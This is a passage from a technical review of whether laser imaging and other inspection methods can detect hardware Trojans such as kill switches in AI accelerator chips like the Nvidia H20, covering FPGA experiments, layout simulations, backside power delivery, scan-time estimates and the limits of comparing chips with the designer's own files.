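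Krachenfels and colleagues argue that LLSI should reveal A2's capacitor because Intel's original LLSI work showed decoupling capacitors, which smooth a chip's power supply. Saß and colleagues also report that LLSI can locate decoupling capacitors. The analogy is reasonable but optimistic. A decoupling capacitor sits directly across the supply and receives the full ripple, whereas the capacitor in a dormant A2 may hold hardly any charge and is charged through other transistors. Those transistors may be easier to see than the capacitor.

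Dopant-level Trojans change a chip's dopants, the impurities that manufacturers put into silicon to control how it conducts. Swapping the type of dopant in a transistor can leave a gate's output stuck at 0 or 1 without adding anything to the chip or moving the transistor or its wires. Krachenfels and colleagues cite earlier measurements showing that reflected light depends on doping, and conclude that such changes "might be detectable", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

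### The layout simulations

Sajjad Parvin's group at the University of Bremen used simulation to study the ASIC question. *Trojan-D2* covers digital Trojans, which are made of ordinary logic gates. The researchers designed a small processor for a commercial 28 nm process and added three Trojans to its layout, each triggered by one particular number. One Trojan forces the result of a calculation to zero, another resets the processor's place in its program, and the third corrupts stored data. They are similar to what a kill switch in an accelerator might be, but on a far smaller scale.

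These Trojans occupy between 25 and 96 square micrometres, or 0.02% to 0.08% of the design. For comparison, a single register occupied about 63 square micrometres on the older 60 nm FPGA that Krachenfels and colleagues had imaged in 2020. All three Trojans appeared when Parvin and colleagues subtracted a simulated image of the clean processor core from a simulated image of the infected core. Some captions in the paper refer to LLSI analysis "on fabricated chip", but both images were simulated, according to its discussion section.

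Parvin, Goli and colleagues, in *LAT-UP*, turned to the analog Trojans, including A2 and the dopant swap. Krachenfels, Tajik and Seifert are co-authors, so the study is a continuation of their argument more than an independent check on it. The simulation calculates the light signal from each region of a transistor roughly as

signal = *V* × *K* × *β* × *P* × *A*

where *V* is the voltage on the region, *P* is the laser power, and *A* is the area of the region under the beam, weighted by the beam's brightness at each point. *K* and *β* depend on the type of transistor and how the factory made it. Adding up the regions gives the signal for a transistor, and adding up the transistors gives the signal for a gate.

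The researchers applied this to four cases:

- **Swapped dopants.** They altered the doping of some transistors in a logic gate and shrank the doped regions of others. The simulated image changed substantially.
- **A longer transistor.** They lengthened one transistor in an inverter from 28 to 32 nm, which delays its signal slightly. The change was visible but weak, and they acknowledge that it might be harder to detect on a real device.
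- **An A2 circuit by itself.** It produced its own pattern in the image.
- **An A2 circuit inside a processor.** It stood out when they subtracted the image of the clean layout.

The dopant result depends heavily on two values the researchers chose. They set the factory-dependent factor for one of the two transistor types at 1.3 normally and 1.05 after the swap, a 19% drop, and call these values "just an assumption". A separate optical calculation supports the weaker claim that the altered region would still modulate light, but it does not establish that the difference would be 19% or that an instrument could tell it from ordinary variation between transistors.

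The added-circuit results have a different weakness. In this model, every powered region of a transistor reflects some signal, so a layout with extra transistors is almost guaranteed to produce a different image. The simulated images contain no drift or measurement noise, and every simulated transistor matches its specification exactly. The simulations are useful for showing how large a difference to expect and how far blur would spread it, but they don't show whether a real microscope would detect it.

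The simulations also assume excellent optics, with a numerical aperture of 3.5. At the same wavelength, their images would be about five times sharper than any from the FPGA experiments.

Both studies need a golden design but no golden chip, which would be a big advantage for a verifier. That advantage is limited because turning a design into an expected image requires knowing how strongly each kind of transistor reflects. Parvin and colleagues consider asking the factory for this information, but the factory may be the party under suspicion. They also consider making a special test chip, which is expensive. They prefer to scatter reference transistors of known sizes around the product itself. These would also show how manufacturing varies across the die. But the designer has to include them before the chip is made, so a regulator with a finished accelerator could not add them.

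### Two older optical methods

*SPARTA* (2020), by Stern, Mehta and colleagues, is the earlier laser method that uses plain LVI to locate flip-flops. It compares the clocked parts of a chip with the clock network in the original design. Like the Bremen simulations, it needs a golden design but no golden chip. SPARTA would not detect the six-gate benchmark Trojan because that Trojan contains no flip-flops.

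SPARTA's results were measured on a 28 nm device. It was probably an FPGA, because a patent application on what appears to be the same method, *Systems and Methods for Laser Probing for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2021), describes tests on a 28 nm PolarFire FPGA. The inventors chose it as an affordable stand-in for an ASIC, since its rows of cells resemble an ASIC's layout and its clock reaches only the flip-flops in use. They built small counters from the same circuit description with the flip-flops in different positions, and could identify a single moved flip-flop from the image.

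The application also describes a check that a verifier could run without a golden design. Chips usually have a scan chain, a test circuit that links flip-flops so that engineers can load and read their contents. The inventors make one map of everything that follows the clock and another of everything that follows a repeating pattern sent through the chain. A flip-flop that appears only on the clock map is suspicious. The check works only if the Trojan has a flip-flop outside the chain and the clock is reaching it. Designs without Trojans can also leave flip-flops off the chain, so the prover would have to explain any that the check flags.

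Photon-emission methods use the infrared light that transistors emit, so they need no laser. In *MARVEL*, Song, Stellari and colleagues (2011) proposed using this light to detect alterations, both with the circuit at rest and with it running. A later IBM study, *Verification of untrusted chips using trusted layout and emission measurements* (Stellari, Song and colleagues, 2014), examined a 90 nm digital test chip. It found that emission images could reveal unexpected or missing light, either of which might indicate a change to the chip.

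The IBM work includes a measurement on a test chip built specifically for checking against a trusted layout, which the LLSI literature lacks. But the chip was made on a 90 nm process, which is very old by the standards of AI accelerators, and the emission is harder to detect on low-voltage chips, so it would be risky to assume that the 2014 result carries over to accelerators.

### Results since 2023

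The Bremen group has since had a 28 nm test chip made, OPTI28, which Parvin and Drechsler present in *Securing Nano-Circuits Against Optical Probing Attack*. It contains digital and analog Trojans, several processor cores, and more than 300 test structures such as single transistors and gates. Their poster lists Trojan detection among its planned uses. Measurements on OPTI28 could settle much of what the simulations leave open, because the researchers have the layout, know where the Trojans are, and can calibrate their model on the single transistors.

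Those measurements do not seem to have been published. The group's later papers are mainly about protecting chips from laser probing. *OPTI-Sim* (Parvin, Goli and colleagues, 2024) simulates probing from layout files so that designers can find weaknesses before manufacture. *Integrating Optical Probing Security Evaluation Framework Into ASIC Design Flow* (Parvin, Sill Torres and Drechsler, 2026), a workshop paper, continues in that direction.

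Other recent work also treats the laser as a threat. *Chypnosis* (2025) uses LLSI to study attacks that extract secrets. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) reports laser probing of 16 nm chiplets, which are small dies that share a package. The 16 nm process is newer than any in *Trojan Awakener*, but the researchers were reading signals, not searching for unknown circuits. No measured LLSI search for Trojans on an ASIC or an AI accelerator has come to light.

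Ordinary failure analysis has gone further, using laser techniques on chips down to about the 5 nm generation, according to the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2024). Engineers doing this work usually have the design files and a known fault to look for, which a verifier might not. Even so, the magazine notes that on advanced chips a slight drift of the equipment can make repeated measurements of the same target look significantly different. Snapshot comparison would be especially vulnerable to this, since it treats a difference between two measurements as evidence of tampering.

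## Whether the laser can reach and resolve an AI accelerator

Two of the three FPGAs in *Trojan Awakener* came with their bare silicon facing up, and all three sat on boards that the researchers could modify. An AI accelerator sits under a cooler, has a much larger power supply and contains far smaller transistors. A verifier could overcome some of the obstacles by spending money and giving up a few chips, but others limit what a laser image can show however much the verifier spends. The worst of these is metal wiring across the back of the die, which the accelerators Nvidia sells today don't have but its products will probably adopt in 2028.

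### Lids, coolers and stacked dies

In a server, a cooler covers the back of the die, where the laser has to enter, and sometimes there is a metal lid between them. Neither is a serious obstacle in a laboratory. Krachenfels and colleagues removed the lid from their PolarFire chip and it kept working, and they imaged all three chips without thinning or polishing the silicon. They advise customers who may want to check a chip for Trojans to buy it in a package without a lid, but accelerator buyers rarely get to choose the package.

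The server version of the H100 can draw 700 watts and would quickly overheat without its cooler. LLSI produces less heat than ordinary probing because it stops the clock, and transistors use most of their power when they switch. But a small current leaks even through transistors that are off. Across the chip's 80 billion transistors, this leakage may add up to tens of watts, which the laboratory has to remove without blocking the laser.

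Most accelerators have stacks of memory beside the processor die, and both sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose wiring connects them. Nvidia's Rubin generation has this layout, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*. The interposer does not block the laser, because it is on the wiring side of the processor. However, each memory stack has a logic die at the bottom, and the metal in the memory dies above hides it from the laser. All data moving between the memory and the processor passes through this logic die, so a Trojan there could corrupt a calculation or cut off the memory. A certificate based on laser images of the processor would have to exclude the memory stacks.

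The number of dies per package is also growing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, measures its packages in reticles. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, roughly 860 square millimetres. TSMC (2026) announced that it was producing 5.5-reticle packages and planned a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large processor dies and 20 memory stacks. A verifier would have to image about ten dies to cover the processors in one such package.

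Some manufacturers also stack processor dies. AMD's MI300 accelerators have had computing dies on top of dies that handle memory traffic and communication since 2023. According to heise online, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed in March 2026 that the company would stack processor dies in Feynman, the generation it plans for 2028. In such a stack the laser can reach the top die at best, so anyone who wanted to hide a kill switch from it would put the circuit in a lower die.

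### The power supply on the board

LLSI needs a ripple on the supply voltage, and circuit boards contain many decoupling capacitors, whose purpose is to prevent one. To impose a ripple, the instrument has to charge and discharge all of them in every cycle. The peak current this takes is

*I* = 2π × *f* × *C* × *V*

where *f* is the frequency of the ripple, *C* is the total capacitance, and *V* is half the difference between the ripple's peak and trough. At the FPGA study's settings of 80,000 hertz and 150 millivolts from peak to trough, every 100 microfarads of capacitance takes about 3.8 amperes. A processor that draws hundreds of watts needs a lot of capacitance to keep its supply steady, so the currents could become very large.

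Krachenfels and colleagues removed the larger capacitors from all three of their boards. On two of them, they also bypassed the built-in voltage regulator, the circuit that sets the supply voltage, and fed the chip from their own. They left the capacitors inside the chip packages alone because they found no documentation of what removing them might do. They describe their method as non-invasive, which is fair for the silicon, but the boards had to be modified. They acknowledge that a device in practical use needs all its capacitors to run reliably, and suggest that manufacturers could add switches to disconnect the capacitors for an inspection.

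No such switches are known to exist on accelerator boards, so a verifier who follows the published method cannot simply put an inspected board back into a data centre. The verifier could instead inspect the chip on a test board built for imaging, before it is mounted on the product's board. This would leave the product's board intact, but the capacitors inside the package and on the die would remain, and the verifier would need the manufacturer's help to build a test board that can run the chip.

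The capacitors also affect how long a scan takes. A stronger ripple gives a clearer image, so the laser can spend less time on each point. A faster ripple also shortens the scan, but capacitors suppress fast ripples more than slow ones. On a board with a lot of capacitance, the verifier may have to accept a weak signal and a slow scan.

### Smaller transistors and thinner silicon

The published LLSI searches used chips from the 28 nm and 20 nm generations. TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100 and H20, on a 4 nm process, and the later Blackwell chips on another 4 nm process that OC3D's *Nvidia to power its next-gen “Feynman”, GPUs with TSMC A16* identifies as N4. These names label generations of manufacturing technology. As Krachenfels and colleagues point out, they do not give the size of transistors or the distance between them, so a laser with a 1 µm beam isn't necessarily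 useless on a 20 nm chip.

Transistor density is a better guide. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on a die of roughly 800 square millimetres, or about 100 per square micrometre. The table covers the three optical setups whose resolution is given in the published work. For each setup, it shows how many H100 transistors would fit, on average, in a square whose sides equal the smallest distance the setup can resolve.

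| Optical setup | Smallest resolvable distance | H100 transistors in a square of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared, air-gap lens | 1.1 µm | about 120 |
| Infrared, solid immersion lens | 0.244 µm | about 6 |
| 785 nm light, solid immersion lens | 0.16 µm | 2 or 3 |

The LLSI experiments that found Trojans used the first setup. None of the three setups would separate every transistor on an H100, and transistors in some areas of memory are packed more tightly than the chip's average.

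This is consistent with Sandia's results at 14 nm, where switching from infrared to 785 nm light removed nearly all of the crosstalk. The shorter wavelength also let Beutler probe the two types of transistor in a logic gate separately. He reported that every leading-edge chipmaker was already using visible-light probing in 2021, and most were working on chips well beyond 14 nm.

The drawback is that silicon absorbs this light. The fraction that survives a round trip through silicon of thickness *t* is about

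*T* = e^(−2*t*/*L*)

where *L* is the distance over which the light fades to 37% of its original strength. At 785 nm, *L* is about 10 µm. A die cut from a standard wafer can be more than 700 µm thick, and essentially no light would make it through and back. With 5 µm of silicon left, a little over a third would. This is why Beutler gives 5 µm as the usual thickness for 785 nm probing. In one example, an FPGA thinned to about 3 µm still worked. The next step he foresaw was 577 nm light, for which the silicon would have to be about 1 µm thick, and chips that thin typically need cooling while they run.

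An accelerator is harder to thin because its die is so large. A square die of 800 square millimetres is about 28 mm across, and the remaining silicon would have to be a few micrometres thick everywhere, on a die that may not be perfectly flat. Participants at a November 2025 meeting of failure-analysis engineers noted that heat and thinning requirements often determine which wavelength a laboratory can use, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (2026). They also discussed thinning only the spot of interest, which helps an engineer who knows where the fault is much more than a verifier who has to search the whole die.

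Thinning also makes the imaging destructive in practice, so a verifier who wants the sharper images should expect to lose the chip. A thinned accelerator may survive long enough for a laboratory to image it, but most of the silicon that spread its heat and gave it strength is gone, and it would be unwise to run it at 700 watts again.

Visible light has two further disadvantages for a Trojan search. Its signal is weaker relative to the noise, so each point takes longer to measure. It also frees charge in the silicon, which makes it "no good for analog" circuits, according to Beutler. The analog Trojan A2 is triggered by the charge on a capacitor, so the light might disturb its state, or even trigger it, during imaging.

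### Probing one transistor and imaging them all

Failure analysts already use lasers on much newer chips than Sandia's. By 2024, engineers had recorded a waveform from a single transistor in a densely packed 5 nm logic cell. The H100's process belongs to the same family, but this result doesn't establish that LLSI would work on an H100, because recording that waveform was a considerably easier task.

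An engineer with a failing chip can check the design files for the suspect transistor's location, its surroundings and its expected signal. For the 5 nm measurement, the engineers set the voltage, temperature and clock speed so that the chip passed its test about half the time. They compared the waveforms from passing and failing runs at the same spot. The laser beam also covered neighbouring circuits, but the signals from those that did the same thing in both runs cancelled out.

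The engineer can also choose a test in which the suspect transistor switches at a different frequency from its neighbours, so that the filter removes their signals. LLSI lacks this advantage because the ripple drives every transistor on the same supply line at the same frequency, so the filter passes the neighbours' signals too. Crosstalk should therefore be worse in an LLSI image than in an LVI image from the same microscope, unless the verifier can find another way to separate the signals.

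The other difference is time. An engineer can spend minutes on one transistor, but examining all 80 billion on an H100 would take about 2,500 years even at one second each.

Finding a Trojan only requires noticing that an area looks wrong, though, and that depends on how large the change is compared with the blur. At an H100's average transistor density, an added circuit of about 1,000 transistors, roughly what it takes to recognise a 128-bit trigger value, would occupy 10 square micrometres. Even the air-gap lens could in principle pick out an area that size, which is a square about 3 µm on each side. A Trojan of six gates with four transistors each would fit in a square half a micrometre wide. Under the air-gap lens, it would change the brightness of a single blurred spot that also contains about a hundred other transistors. The solid immersion lens would resolve the same six gates into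 about four squares.

Rewiring is much harder to see. If it changes the state of only two existing transistors, it affects less than 2% of the transistors in one air-gap spot, and about a third of those in one immersion-lens spot. A change of less than 2% would be easy to confuse with drift or ordinary variation between chips. The infrared immersion lens matters a lot for finding small Trojans, and it requires much less thinning of the chip than visible light does. An LLSI search of a 4 nm or 5 nm chip with such a lens would be a natural next experiment, but no one seems to have published one.

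### How long a full scan would take

Even where the laser can resolve enough detail, a full search may take too long. The FPGA study scanned small areas, but its settings allow a rough estimate for an accelerator. The die has an area of 800 square millimetres, or 8 × 10⁸ square micrometres. If each pixel is 0.25 µm on a side, the image needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ pixels. Krachenfels and colleagues spent at least 2.1 milliseconds on each pixel. At that rate, one microscope would need about 310 days of continuous scanning to image one die.

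Pixel size has the largest effect because halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels. The 0.25 µm value is an assumption, chosen to match the best infrared lens the researchers cite. Their own lens was about four times less sharp, so it would not need pixels this small.

| Assumption | Time for one image |
|---|---|
| 0.25 µm pixels, 2.1 ms each | about 310 days |
| 0.5 µm pixels, 2.1 ms each | about 78 days |
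| 0.125 µm pixels, 2.1 ms each | about 3.4 years |
| 0.25 µm pixels, 5 ms each | about 2 years |

The third row is probably closest to what a careful verifier would want from the better lens, because an image normally needs at least two pixels across the smallest resolvable distance to record all the detail the lens can resolve. The fourth row uses the longest time per pixel in the FPGA study, which the researchers needed for one of their images of the six-gate Trojan.

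The time needed per pixel depends on the strength of the signal, which here is the ripple in the supply voltage. If the noise is random, averaging for four times as long halves it, so doubling the ripple should cut the scanning time to about a quarter for the same clarity. The power supply's design could easily change the estimated scanning time by a factor of ten in either direction.

Other assumptions make the estimate optimistic. It covers only one supply line and one clock cycle, and a full inspection would probably need several of each. It also leaves out the time needed to move between areas, refocus and repeat doubtful measurements. The FPGA researchers saw their focus drift during much shorter scans, and they recommend a temperature-controlled room in a building that absorbs shocks. Holding the equipment steady for most of a year would be difficult, so the verifier would have to split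 the work into many short scans, each starting with the chip in exactly the same state.

More microscopes would help, but they cannot all image the same die at once. With 310 microscopes and 310 chips of the same model, a laboratory could image a different part of each chip and finish in about a day. But it would have examined only a small part of each chip, and the combined image would be accurate for any one of them only if all 310 were identical, which is part of what the verifier is trying to establish.

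A government that had a few dozen microscopes and strongly suspected one chip model could still carry out a 310-day scan. Scanning time rules out imaging every accelerator in a data centre, but not an occasional thorough inspection.

### When power wiring covers the back

In a conventional chip, power and signal wires share the layers above the transistors. As chips shrink, these wires have less room, and the thin power wires lose more voltage. Backside power delivery solves this by moving the power wires to the other face of the die. According to Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025), the manufacturer thins the wafer to less than 100 nanometres, which may require bonding it to a second wafer for support. It then builds metal layers on the back and connects them to the transistors through vertical metal links.

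This leaves the transistors with dense metal on both sides, which reflects the laser beam before it reaches them. A better lens, a shorter wavelength or thinner silicon would not help. Imaging through the front of the chip is no easier, because the front typically has more than ten metal layers.

At failure analysts' main conference in 2023, many were apprehensive about manufacturers' plans to adopt such wiring. By 2024 it was clear that the wiring would make laser-based failure analysis unworkable on chips that use it. *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* reported that engineers at a November 2025 session, opened by William Lo of Nvidia, called the technology disruptive. The abstract of an October 2026 conference talk, *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data*, predicts that laser voltage probing and photon emission "will no longer work" because light cannot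 reach the transistors.

Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells failure-analysis equipment, considers laser access to the transistors effectively impossible unless someone first cuts through the metal with a focused ion beam, which uses charged particles to remove material. An engineer can open a small hole this way to inspect one suspected fault. But a verifier who wants to see the whole die would have to remove most of the wiring that powers it, and LLSI works only on a powered chip.

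The main substitute is electron-beam probing, which detects voltages by directing electrons at the chip. Electron beams can resolve much finer detail than light, but sources disagree about how well they get through metal. Thermo Fisher Scientific claims that the beam can pass through a chip's wiring to the transistors, but the company sells the tools. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* says that the beam needs a direct line of sight to each signal, and proposes software for finding the best places to cut holes from the front. If the paper is right, electron beams are much better suited to diagnosing known faults than to searching for unknown circuits.

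Engineers are considering several other methods:

- **Infrared emission at longer wavelengths.** Detectors made of mercury cadmium telluride can pick up light from transistors at wavelengths of up to about 2.5 µm. Electronic Device Failure Analysis reports that they give better images of chips with backside power than the usual detectors do, at greater cost and complexity. This conflicts with the October 2026 prediction that photon emission will stop working. Longer wavelengths also give blurrier images.
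- **Heat imaging.** Lock-in thermography switches a fault on and off electrically and looks for heat that follows the same rhythm, which can reach the surface through metal.
- **Terahertz pulses.** These are electrical pulses that travel along the chip's wiring and reflect from a break or a leak. White, Alton and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Developments in EOTPR Towards a Fully Automated Tool*, present two cases in which the method located a fault within a die. Until now, engineers have used it mostly on packages.
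- **Built-in test circuits.** Designers can add more connections for reading a chip's internal state and for switching parts of it on and off from outside.

X-ray and acoustic imaging are also on the list, mainly for finding physical defects.

Most of these methods look for signs of a fault, such as a leak, a crack or an unexpected hot spot. A dormant Trojan may produce none of these, because it is a working circuit that has not yet been triggered. Built-in test circuits give access to working logic, but the prover designs them, and a dishonest prover could leave the Trojan out of their reach. No published replacement can map the state of idle circuits across an area of the die, as LLSI does.

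### Which accelerators are affected, and when

Backside power delivery is already on the market. Intel uses it in the 18A process, with which it makes its Panther Lake processors, according to Mujtaba in *TSMC’s A16 ‘1.6nm’ Node Promises 10% Speed Boost or 20% Power Cut*. Those are ordinary computer processors, not AI accelerators. In November 2026, Intel's chief executive said the company had signed its first outside customer for the 18A family but did not name the customer, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel Lands an Unnamed External Customer for Its 18A-P Node*.

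TSMC matters more because it makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Its first process with backside power is A16. The process is intended for AI and high-performance computing, according to the title of TSMC's technical paper in material from the VLSI Symposium (2026), a chip technology conference. TSMC scheduled mass production for the fourth quarter of 2026, and Mujtaba expects products that use it in 2027 or 2028. TSMC says another process with backside power, A12, is due in 2029 and is also for AI.

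| Accelerator | Process | Power wiring on the back |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H20) | TSMC 4 nm | no |
| Nvidia Blackwell | TSMC 4 nm | no |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC 3 nm | no |
| AMD MI400 series | TSMC 2 nm, reportedly | no |
| Nvidia Feynman, due in 2028 | TSMC A16, reportedly | yes, if reports are right |

The entry for Rubin comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Reportedly The First & Only Customer For TSMC’s Bleeding-Edge A16 Process*, and the one for AMD comes from Tom's Hardware. Reports conflict on whether Nvidia has confirmed the A16 process for Feynman. Jon Peddie Research wrote after Nvidia's March 2026 conference that Huang had confirmed it, but in August TweakTown noted that neither Nvidia nor TSMC had confirmed a report that Feynman would use A16. Feynman's stacked dies are better established, and they would hide part of the chip from a laser whichever process Nvidia chooses.

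The H20's power wiring therefore does not block laser imaging. Nor does the power wiring in the Blackwell and Rubin chips that companies are installing now, many of which will probably still be running in the early 2030s. A verifier who spends several years developing LLSI for accelerators could use it on those chips, but the method would be ready just as the most advanced new chips became impossible to inspect with it. Manufacturers are making the change to get faster chips and lower power consumption, and a verifier can hardly expect them to give up these benefits.

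### Is non-destructive imaging impossible?

Some researchers working on AI treaties have concluded that inspecting finished chips is not viable. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how one country could check another's compliance with an AI agreement, and whether the chips involved could contain circuits for evading it. For a leading chip with tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, they write that "no non-destructive technique is known" for imaging them all.

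The paper mentions one destructive method, in which a laboratory images a layer of the chip with a scanning microscope, removes it and repeats this with the next. In theory this could recover the whole design, but it may not be feasible. The main drawback is that it destroys the chip. According to the paper, there is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so destroying dozens would not guarantee that the others are clean.

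The claim about imaging is literally correct, and LLSI results do not contradict it. With the best infrared lens, each resolvable square of an H100 would contain about six transistors, and the image would have fewer pixels than the chip has transistors. LLSI shows the transistors but not the layers of wiring that determine what they do together. Visible light comes closer to resolving individual transistors, but it requires thinning that probably ends the chip's working life. The laser shows nothing useful on a chip with backside power.

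A verifier may not need an image of every transistor, so the claim is less decisive than it sounds. On 28 nm and 20 nm FPGAs, LLSI revealed small changes even though its lens could not separate the transistors involved, and it left the dies intact. Harack and colleagues are right that such a method could not prove two chips identical. It could still show that they differ, or that a difference above a certain size is unlikely. On the H20, infrared LLSI might detect a circuit of a thousand transistors, but probably not a single rewired gate.

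How useful that is depends partly on the agreement. Harack and colleagues say random inspection can be a real constraint when cheating requires modified hardware on a large scale. If a single modified chip would be enough, for example by letting an outsider into a protected group of chips, they consider inspecting finished chips hopeless. They also recommend further research on the practical limits of such inspection. For laser imaging, the most informative step would be to build Trojans of several known sizes into a chip on a 4 nm or 5 nm process and measure which of them an LLSI search finds.

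## What the image is compared with

A verifier compares an LLSI image of an H20 with a reference, which is a record of what a chip without hidden functions looks like, and lists the differences. If there are none, the chip matches the reference, but this is reassuring only if the reference itself contains no hidden functions.

### Golden chips and golden designs

With a golden chip, the laboratory can compare images of the suspect chip directly with images of the golden one, as Krachenfels and colleagues did with their FPGAs. Nobody has to understand the circuit or predict how it will reflect light. But someone has to vouch for the golden chip. If the prover picks it, the verifier has only the prover's word that it has no Trojans. If the verifier buys one on the open market, it comes from the same design and the same factory as the suspect chip, and probably has any Trojans the suspect chip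 has.

A golden design is a set of design files that the verifier trusts. Designers describe a chip in something like a programming language, and software turns the description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. Other software then turns the netlist into a layout, which gives the shape and position of everything the factory should make. A laboratory can compare the layout with images of a real chip. The designer has all of these files. The foundry, the company that manufactures the chip, needs only the layout. A verifier normally has none of them and has to ask the designer for them.

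### When the designer is the suspect

For an H20 the designer is Nvidia, which is also the prover. The case against relying on its files, or on a chip it supplies, is short:

1. Comparing a chip with a reference reveals only the ways in which the two differ.
2. The reference is either the designer's files or a chip that the foundry made from them.
3. If the designer added a kill switch, it is in the files, and therefore in every chip that the foundry makes from them.
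4. So the chip and the reference both contain the kill switch, and the comparison finds nothing.

No improvement in microscopes would change this. But the argument applies only to functions that were in the design from the start. If the foundry altered the layout, its chips would no longer match the designer's files, and good enough images would expose the change. They would also expose chips that a middleman swapped or modified on the way to the customer. A golden chip is a worse reference than a golden design for catching a dishonest foundry, because a change to the layout ends up in every chip from the production line, including the golden one.

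| Who added the function | Comparison with a chip from the same production line | Comparison with the designer's files |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | finds nothing | finds nothing |
| A supplier whose circuit block the designer used | finds nothing | finds nothing |
| The foundry, in every chip | finds nothing | can expose it |
| A middleman, in some chips | can expose it | can expose it |

The supplier is an awkward case because an honest designer could hand over infected files in good faith.

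If China's regulator compared an H20 with Nvidia's design files and found a perfect match, it would have good evidence that TSMC built what Nvidia ordered. That would be useful to Nvidia, which has reasons to worry about what happens to its designs in other companies' factories, but it would give the regulator almost no evidence about whether the design itself contains hidden functions.

The second premise is the weakest, because a verifier can sometimes find a reference that the designer did not choose. Suppose Nvidia added a kill switch only to chips meant for China. If the H20 and H100 use the same die design, comparing an H20 with an H100 sold to an American customer might expose the switch. But Nvidia could avoid this by putting the same switch in every chip and using it only on some.

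The comparison is useful even against a dishonest designer. If Nvidia deleted the kill switch from the files before handing them over, the chip would contain a circuit that the files lack, and the comparison could expose it. To pass, Nvidia would have to leave the kill switch in the files, where anyone who reads them might find it.

### Reading the design, and what it costs

The obvious reply is to have independent reviewers read the design. They would search the source description for anything that serves no declared purpose and check that the netlist and layout follow from that description. The laboratory would then image chips to confirm that the foundry built that layout. All of these steps are necessary. Without the imaging, for example, Nvidia could show reviewers one design and manufacture another.

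An accelerator's design is easier to read than its 80 billion transistors suggest, because much of the die consists of copies. The H100, for example, has 144 copies of its main processing unit, and a reviewer needs to read that unit's description only once. A reviewer also doesn't have to guess a trigger value, and neither does someone inspecting the silicon. However, a designer can disguise a hidden function as a test feature or an ordinary mistake. It is hard to say how often reviewers would notice, but a certificate requires an estimate of that, just as it requires one for the microscope.

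In 2010 Huawei opened a centre where security-cleared British staff examined the code in its telecoms equipment. In 2018 the centre's oversight board concluded that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the reviewers could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. For a chip, imaging would let reviewers check whether the circuits match the design they had read.

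Sharing the design files would reveal trade secrets. Accelerator designs are among Nvidia's most valuable assets, and Chinese companies, including Huawei, are trying to build competing products. Few companies would give such files to the government of a competitor's home country. US export controls might also forbid it, since they restrict advanced chip technology as well as the chips. Reviewers trusted by both sides could read the files on Nvidia's premises and take away only their conclusions, but it is not obvious who they would be.

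A very capable inspection exposes secrets even if the prover hands over nothing. Anthony Levi, an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California (USC), helped develop an X-ray method that can map a chip's wiring. In USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019), he said that with it, "hiding intellectual property in a chip is over". He also imagined the method contributing to a certification process for chips. A prover might well agree to certification but object to images that reveal the chip's design.

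### Building a reference by taking chips apart

A verifier can get closer to a trustworthy golden chip by stripping some chips layer by layer, a destructive method Harack and colleagues mention. The laboratory photographs each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which can resolve a few nanometres. Software joins the photographs, traces the wires and contacts, and reconstructs the layout and netlist. Engineers then compare these with the designer's versions.

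Dismantling a chip can also produce a reference for laser imaging, if the laboratory takes LLSI images of the chip before destroying it. If the dismantled chip matches a reviewed design, the verifier can use its images as a clean reference for other chips. The verifier then no longer has to calculate how each transistor should reflect light, which was the weak point of the Bremen simulations, but it must assume that the destroyed chip was representative of the others.

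In principle, the verifier could also use the reconstructed netlist instead of the designer's files. China's regulator, for example, could dismantle several H20s without asking Nvidia and try to work out what every circuit does. But the reconstructed netlist would lack the names and comments that make a design readable, and reconstructing one for a leading chip may not be feasible. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) says that destructive reverse engineering can confirm a chip's structure but requires specialised facilities, expensive equipment, skilled analysts and a lot of time for each device.

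Destroying the chip also makes the result hard for anyone else to check. Others cannot examine the working chip after a laboratory reports a backdoor, and they cannot tell whether a laboratory that found nothing searched carefully. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on secure hardware, suggests doing the analysis in public and secretly including some chips with known modifications. If the laboratory misses those, its clean results are weak evidence. Such a test would also measure the detection rate, which inspecting real chips cannot do. However, the manufacturer would have to make the modified chips, which could create new opportunities for attack, according to the notes.

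### The Bochum experiment

A German-led team measured how well electron microscopy detects changes to a chip, and Puschner, Moos and colleagues present the results in their slides, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. A red team made changes, and a blue team tried to find them. They used four chips that Thorben Moos had designed during his doctoral research, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes.

The red team could not alter finished chips, so it altered the design files. This has the same effect, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (March 2023), because the blue team looks for any mismatch between the chips and the design files. The blue team did not know what the changes were or where to look. The LLSI experiments on FPGAs did not include a blind test like this.

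Chip designers build logic from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for gates and memory elements, and fill the gaps with filler cells that do nothing. The red team created ten mismatches on each chip. In four of them, the chip had a logic cell where the files showed filler, and in the other six it had a different logic cell from the one in the files. Across the four chips, that made 40 mismatches among 3.4 million cells. The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are. Software then checked every cell against the files.

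| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Hours of imaging | about 34 | about 23 | about 53 | about 36 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
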